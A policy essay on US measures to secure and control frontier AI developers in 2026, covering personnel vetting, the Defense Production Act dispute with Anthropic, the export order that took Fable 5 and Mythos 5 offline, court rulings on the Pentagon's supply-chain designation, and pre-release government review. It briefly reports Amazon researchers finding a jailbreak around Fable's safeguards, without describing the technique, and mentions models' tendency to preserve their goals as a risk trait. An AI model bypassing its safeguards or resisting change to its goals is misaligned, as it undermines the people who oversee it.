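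Aschenbrenner distinguished between the weights and the research methods behind them, which employees carry in their heads. He thought protecting the methods was more urgent, and that only a few dozen people at each company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. He noted that trading firms protect such secrets even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. He also predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but it is hard to know whether he was right, since a successful theft would probably stay secret.

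Such measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that keeping 90% of the pace of American research is better than letting China steal all of its results, but this assumes that strict security stops every leak and that ordinary security stops none. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, puts the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026. If security slowed American research by 10% and Chinese research kept its pace, the lead would shrink by roughly 1.2 months a year. The measures would be worthwhile if they prevented thefts that would have shrunk it by more.

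In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, a War on the Rocks article, Arnold (2025) proposed reserving the strictest rules for the most dangerous models. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, would barely regulate low-risk models. Developers of intermediate models would have to run safety tests, disclose the results and keep the weights secret. For high-risk models, he wanted government-audited data centers, staff with security clearances, and a classification system that makes the models state secrets. He was responding to Amodei, who had proposed that developers disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supported disclosure but argued that it does nothing to stop spies. He cited a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center.

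Arnold's tiers would keep most of the burden off ordinary developers. His top tier is harder to apply, because it depends partly on traits that are hard to measure, such as strategic planning and a model's tendency to preserve its goals. A hacking test like AISI's would give a clearer threshold. The top tier would also be costly for business, since a company could not sell a state secret to the general public. It would suit models that a developer keeps for its own research or for the government.

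### Four ways to enforce security

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, examined seven American security programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a program needs a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a means of enforcement, and that weakness in any of these leaves gaps. DCSA's late inspections are an example of weak checking. Mitch and colleagues then compared four options for AI:

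| Option | Whom it binds | Main sanction | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Penalties, suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
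| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. The clearance program most resembles the second option, because companies enter it by choosing government work. Dubach's revenue figures suggest this incentive is weak for frontier developers, at least for now. The first option wouldn't depend on that incentive, but would need an act of Congress. Mitch and colleagues think the first option may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm.

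The fourth option could still help in the meantime. Even without a new law, the government could let developers use its personnel vetting and have government hackers test the developers' defenses.

### Foreign-born researchers

Strict personnel rules would exclude many of the people who build frontier models, since normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. Developers do not publish figures for their own staff. In a more recent count of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38%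 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

Export law can restrict these employees even where no clearance is necessary. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents. Defense contractors and chipmakers have worked with it for decades, mostly by controlling access to stored files. A frontier model is harder to handle because it can produce controlled information on request. If an Indian chemist in California tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and the answer contains controlled technology, the company may have exported that technology to India.

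Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries without a license. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, so a company must apply for a license for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. Arms exports fall under separate, stricter rules, which include a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. A developer can't always tell in advance which set of rules will cover a model's answer.

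The bluntest response would be to bar foreign employees from frontier models. Administration officials floated that idea in 2026, but industry objections kept it out of the June executive order. An export order that month did briefly force Anthropic to shut foreign staff out of two models. A ban would be simple to enforce and close off one route for spies. Insider theft is a real risk, and federal prosecutors have charged a Chinese national with stealing AI technology from Google. But a ban would also drive away researchers who have done nothing wrong. China actively recruits people like them, and some would take their knowledge to a competitor.

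Just Security proposes that developers adapt technology control plans, the documents in which other exporters set out who may see what. The amount of vetting would depend on a person's access:

- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- Those who query unreleased models or run biological and hacking tests would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contact with foreign officials.
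- The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous checks afterwards.

The company would also log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce. Chinese nationals could still work on most models but would probably have to stay out of tests that try to elicit weapons information. This plan focuses on the employees who could do the most damage and does not treat nationality alone as proof of danger. It would catch a spy only if the vetting uncovered suspicious contacts, so the company would still need to limit copying of the weights.

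California law complicates the deeper checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A June 2026 presidential memorandum offers developers help with vetting. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation.

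That would protect sources, but the employee might never learn what the government had found. Applicants for ordinary industrial clearances have better protection. The Pentagon's hearings office reviews the government's stated reasons before it can deny or revoke a clearance. In one year the office examined 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate. If vetting for AI jobs had a similar error rate and no right of appeal, some researchers would lose access because of uncorrected mistakes.

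### Clearance times and release schedules

Suppose a developer hires a researcher on January 1 to work on its newest model, and the job requires a Top Secret clearance. At the current average of 243 days, the clearance arrives on September 1. By jhallard's estimate, a model is no longer at the frontier within about three months. If new models appear on April 1 and July 1, the researcher starts two generations late, a month before a third new model is due. A Secret clearance would arrive on July 17, also two generations late.

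The example shows the worst case for a single employee. The researcher could do less sensitive work while waiting, and each person waits only once, not once per model. The transition would be harder because existing teams would all need clearances at the same time. In March 2026, DCSA already had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases awaiting decisions. A thousand Top Secret applications from AI companies would increase the Top Secret backlog by a third. A law could ease the transition by allowing temporary access or by starting with the small group of employees who can copy weights. Accrediting a secure building would take longer than either kind of clearance. It would take 12 to 18 months, or four to six model generations, though a developer would go through it only once per site.

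Secured sites and vetted staff would also place a lasting burden on companies. Dubach argues that serious classified work requires separate hiring, buildings and security procedures, and jhallard expects clearances to divide a company's workforce and slow communication. This burden would be smaller if fewer people needed clearances.

### From supervision to direction

Security rules govern how a company guards its product, while the Defense Production Act lets the government order a company to put federal orders ahead of others. Congress passed the act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, and later governments used it to expand the supply of metals and to redirect medical goods during the COVID pandemic. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's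 terms, while Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

It is uncertain whether the Act would allow this. Rozenshtein argues that it depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. An order for a model that Anthropic already sells would resemble an order for steel. The government's authority to make Anthropic train a new version without refusals is less clear. jhallard notes that even for ventilators and masks, it is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make a new product. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had not passed the law to give Hegseth and President Trump this kind of power. The question never reached a court. Lawfare reported that the administration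 had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

Some writers on AI policy expect pressure of this kind to lead to "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains control of a company without buying it. The government might place permanent inspectors on site, as it does at nuclear power plants, then require approval for large training runs, and finally appoint directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. These writers think officials would prefer this to full ownership because frontier developers are very expensive and many belong to larger companies. Security clearances could be an early step, but they wouldn't necessarily lead to the later ones. A contractor that dislikes the terms of its clearance can stop taking classified work, but a company can't refuse a valid order under the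 Defense Production Act.

The main practical objection to government control is that a laboratory's staff, its most valuable asset, may leave. According to jhallard, much of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is unwritten and spread among specialists, many of them rich enough to quit. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they can join a rival immediately. jhallard also argues that money alone does not rebuild such a team. Meta hired top researchers from competitors at great expense but did not regain a place among the leaders.

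The essay imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain a model. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, projects slow down, and investors start to worry that the state will take the company's technology. The company then needs a government rescue, which brings federal directors and clearance requirements, and by the end officials control a laboratory that has fallen behind. The scenario covers only one company, and researchers would have fewer places to go if the same rules applied to every American developer. The February dispute is only a partial test, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain anything. Still, the company stayed at the frontier after that confrontation, announcing Mythos in April.

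Automation could weaken the objection further. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The government has decades of experience managing the second kind of company, and board seats and personal liability work well on executives. But if software takes over the researchers' work, more of the know-how will be stored in weights and code, which a foreign intelligence service could steal. Government control would then be easier to impose, and secure sites would matter more with or without that control.

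## Export controls and government blacklisting

Export controls limit what a company may send abroad or show to foreigners. The United States has one set of export rules for weapons and another for civilian goods with military uses. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the civilian rules to Anthropic's newest models. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supplier three months earlier.

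### Arms rules and dual-use rules

The State Department runs the stricter system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Its list has 21 categories, from rifles to warships, and includes technical data such as blueprints. An American company that makes anything on the list must register with the department and pay a yearly fee of at least $3,000, even if it never exports. To sell abroad, it also needs a license that names the goods, the buyer and the final use. State consults the Pentagon and considers whether the sale serves American security and foreign policy. It must notify Congress of the largest sales, and it normally refuses exports to China, Russia and Iran.

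The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and most other commercial products. Companies do not have to register. An exporter looks up its product on a control list with ten categories, such as electronics and computers, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most exports need no license. For those that do, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application, according to S&P Global (2026).

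BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now requires a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers. The National Law Review describes an April 2025 letter that required a license for Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and three months later Commerce reversed its position without publishing a document.

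Under either system, a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for each violation was about $1.27 million under the arms rules and $374,000 under the dual-use rules, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher.

In August 2024 the arms maker RTX, formerly Raytheon, agreed to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations of arms export rules. RTX had misclassified some products and exported them without the right licenses, including to China. Employees had also carried laptops with controlled data into Russia, Iran and Lebanon. RTX had reported the violations itself. The State Department suspended half of the penalty on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance, and required an outside compliance officer. The full penalty was about 0.25% of RTX's sales that year. Losing permission to export would threaten a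 company of that size much more than the fine.

The Biden administration wrote the first export rule for model weights in January 2025. Exporters needed a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, and applications for destinations outside a short list of allies faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, but the National Law Review found that Commerce had only stopped enforcing it. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, so officials could have revived it without writing a new rule. They issued the order to Anthropic under other powers.

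### The order to Anthropic, day by day

Officials already distrusted Anthropic when the new models came out. Some weeks earlier, the company had given the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, that would get access to its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. Officials approved the list, but Anthropic later added about 50 names. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before the public release.

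On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work.

**Thursday, June 11.** Amazon's researchers had told Anthropic that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with the White House on another subject, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or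 the next morning.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

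The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but blocking users by location would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule treats a foreign national in the United States as a foreign recipient. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. If Commerce had counted each foreign user as a separate violation, a thousand such users could have exposed the company to about $374 million in civil penalties. According to Mondaq, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship. That could make a narrower shutdown possible next time.

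**June 14 to 25.** Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 18, members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking about his use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On **Friday, June 26**, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, and Fable stayed off. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

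Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch Amazon's technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### How long the shutdown lasted

Published accounts of the shutdown's length range from two to three weeks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days, which is correct for the legal restriction, from June 12 to June 30. The public was without Fable for between 18 and 19 days, because access did not return until July 1. Two weeks fits only the approved users of Mythos 5, who got permission on June 26.

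Accounts of Mythos 5, which had never been available to the public, also differ. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the June 26 approval covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and describes the final outcome as a return to the status quo. That is right for Fable, apart from the new safeguard, but not for Mythos 5. When Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore the model to its other partners, including foreign ones. In July the National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions. Officials still had a say in who could use the model after the controls formally ended.

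### What the two sides say

The government's case comes mainly from officials who spoke to reporters, including for Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic set out much of its case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and people close to the company supplied the rest.

| Point in dispute | Government officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway | It had told officials about the release beforehand and received explicit approval |
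| The jailbreak | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" | The technique found minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| The request to withdraw | Anthropic dismissed the problem and would not pause access | It did not refuse to resolve the issue, and officials gave it no details of the threat |
| Other companies | No other model had passed the bar set by Mythos | The same standard would stop almost all new frontier releases |

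Anthropic has published more evidence than the government has. It reported that eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's findings. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and on June 12 officials could not rule out that the bypass would expose something worse. A short pause while both sides examined it would have been easier to justify than a ban of more than two weeks. The new classifier also suggests that the government's request for a fix was reasonable, even if 90 minutes was not enough time to make one.

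Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global quotes him as saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extremely strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI reached that view only after the order, but the government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

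Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, because an "is informed" letter doesn't require their review. An application to export a single machine tool can therefore receive more review than an order that shut down a product used around the world. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules for everyone.

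### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions cited in Lutnick's letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

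A more basic problem is that a customer who uses Fable never receives the model, because the weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

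Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign user could extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation. This means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but BIS does not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat a model more strictly.

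Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested relying instead on the controlled information that a model's answers may contain. This would fit the existing rules better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its case, so the courts may never decide the question. The threat of controls is useful to the government even without a ruling. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds. Every developer would then know in advance which abilities require a license,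 and the government could not single out a company without changing the rule.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had used a different power in March, the supply-chain risk designation, which lets it exclude a supplier whose products could expose sensitive systems to spying or sabotage. The government had never before applied one to an American company, according to Herrera and Nolan.

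The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

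Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no supplier could have a veto over the military. On February 27, after Anthropic refused to change its terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

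Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote the memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press. Michael later said the complaint about approval referred to a meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call to get permission for an exception to the company's limits.

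Michael gave a simpler reason on CNBC on November 20, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons makers cannot depend on a tool with such limits. This is a sound reason to choose another supplier. But the restrictions Michael described are much broader than the two at the center of the California case, and a restriction written into a contract is different from hidden sabotage.

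### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation. The statute behind it defines the risk as one that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic fit that description. The government had dropped its claim that the company could get into a model already running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

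Only the government's distrust of Anthropic remained, and Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them. Their behavior supported this finding. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, made days before the designation, implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract that "we are very close here". Lin also held that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but that it had gone too far by trying to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The Justice Department had already retreated from that ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that its lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

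On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the law requires a malicious supplier. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates. The judges also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

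The rulings conflict on the Constitution, because the D.C. Circuit rejected free-speech and due-process arguments much like those Lin accepted. Their statutory holdings are compatible, since each court interpreted a different statute. The majority's reasoning about updates could apply to any AI company that supplies the military with new versions of its models. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

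Anthropic filed that petition to the full court on October 13. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In late November the second designation was still in force, and Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

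### Allies and the American off switch

The June order cut off friendly countries as completely as hostile ones. At the G7 summit later that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm both the economies that rely on its AI and the companies that sell it. Foreign banks and utilities now have to consider whether a decision in Washington could disable their software, even if they have done nothing wrong.

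Few of them can avoid both American and Chinese technology. The National Law Review puts the two countries' share of the computing power for frontier AI at about 90%. Many national AI projects elsewhere start from an American or Chinese model. An advanced model from the United Arab Emirates, for example, is built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers who fear a cutoff can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and many already use such models because they are cheap. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models. That figure covers one platform and is weak evidence about large companies that buy directly from developers, but it shows that switching is practical.

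### Weights that anyone can download

Export controls can help keep a closed model's weights in the country, but no order can recall weights that a developer has published. The dual-use rules also generally exempt published software, and the 2025 rule on model weights covered only closed models.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an order to an American company would not affect them. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that same month and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. A leaderboard covers only some of a model's abilities, but CAISI's estimates also suggest a lag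 of months rather than years.

Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use such a delay. The June order at first undermined that purpose by taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders too. Lutnick's second letter corrected this for American organizations. A better-designed control would exempt trusted defenders in allied countries from the start.

### The encryption cases of the 1990s

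American officials faced a similar problem with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 1996 the arms rules treated strong encryption software as a munition. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The government did not apply the same controls to books, so people overseas could buy a copy and scan the code into a computer.

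Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and authors too little protection from delay. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

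These cases did not exempt software from export law. According to Tech Policy Press, the policy debates that followed settled that the government can control intangible code. But if the Commerce Department ordered an American developer not to publish a model's weights, the developer could make an argument much like Bernstein's. The developer's case would be harder in one respect, because a programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A court might therefore regard weights as a machine rather than as speech. A scientific paper explaining how to train the model would have a much stronger claim to protection, and it could help a foreign rival build its own model.

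## Government approval before release

The June export order took Anthropic's models away from customers who were already using them. Under an approval system, a company has to wait for an authority to examine its product before releasing it. Governments have run such systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors for decades. For each system, they have to decide which products need approval, who tests them, what standard they must meet, who makes the decision, how long it takes and where a company can appeal. The table gives the American rules.

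| | New aircraft designs | New medicines | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new type of civil aircraft | Any new drug, before general sale | Building or running a commercial reactor |
| Who tests | The manufacturer, partly through employees who act for the regulator | The manufacturer, in clinical trials | The applicant's engineers, whose analysis the regulator's staff check |
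| Standard | Detailed design rules. In airliners, a catastrophic failure must be about a one-in-a-billion event per flight hour | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public |
| Who decides | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Time | Typically 5 to 9 years | A target of 8 or 12 months from application, after years of trials | Often several years, though a 2025 executive order called for 18 months at most |
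| Appeal | Federal appeals court | A hearing at the agency, then a federal appeals court | A licensing board, then the commissioners, then a federal appeals court |

In all three industries the company produces most of the evidence and the regulator checks it. This saves the government money, but a company can mislead its regulator. Boeing admitted in 2021 that employees had deceived the FAA about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

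The timetables would suit AI badly because a 12-month review would span about four model generations. Developers also keep changing a model after launch, whereas an approved aircraft design stays the same until the manufacturer applies to change it. An approval law for AI would need a short deadline and a rule about which updates require a new review.

### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but could not break into a network would not meet that test.

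A developer may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The public may wait longer than the partners, because the 30 days cover only the period before the partners get access. Officials help choose the partners, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

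The order sets no standard that a model must meet once the review begins. It gives nobody the power to refuse a release, so there is no formal decision to appeal.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without formally contradicting the president. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer, because the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

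A voluntary system can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, or that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

It is also unclear which agency should do the testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements before the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. But the order gives the main decision to the NSA. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that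 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The NSA can draw on classified knowledge of foreign hackers, but it has far less practice than CAISI in explaining its findings to the public.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House showed it only to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it based on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which several offices share, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a log of everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product, which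 makes sense because a test of an early version could miss abilities that later training adds.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although a review before release would matter more for them than for closed ones, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Including them may be hard, since the mostly Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models have little reason to volunteer for review. In August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

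Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued a few weeks later. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page framework dated July 31. The office claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. A developer that missed the briefings would therefore have to decide, without having read the terms, whether to volunteer.

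### How officials delayed GPT-5.6

The government influenced a major release before the framework existed. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, June 25, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

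Officials had already previewed the model's abilities. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the model's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want this to become the normal way to release models. OpenAI launched a limited preview the next day and gave the government the names of the participants. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

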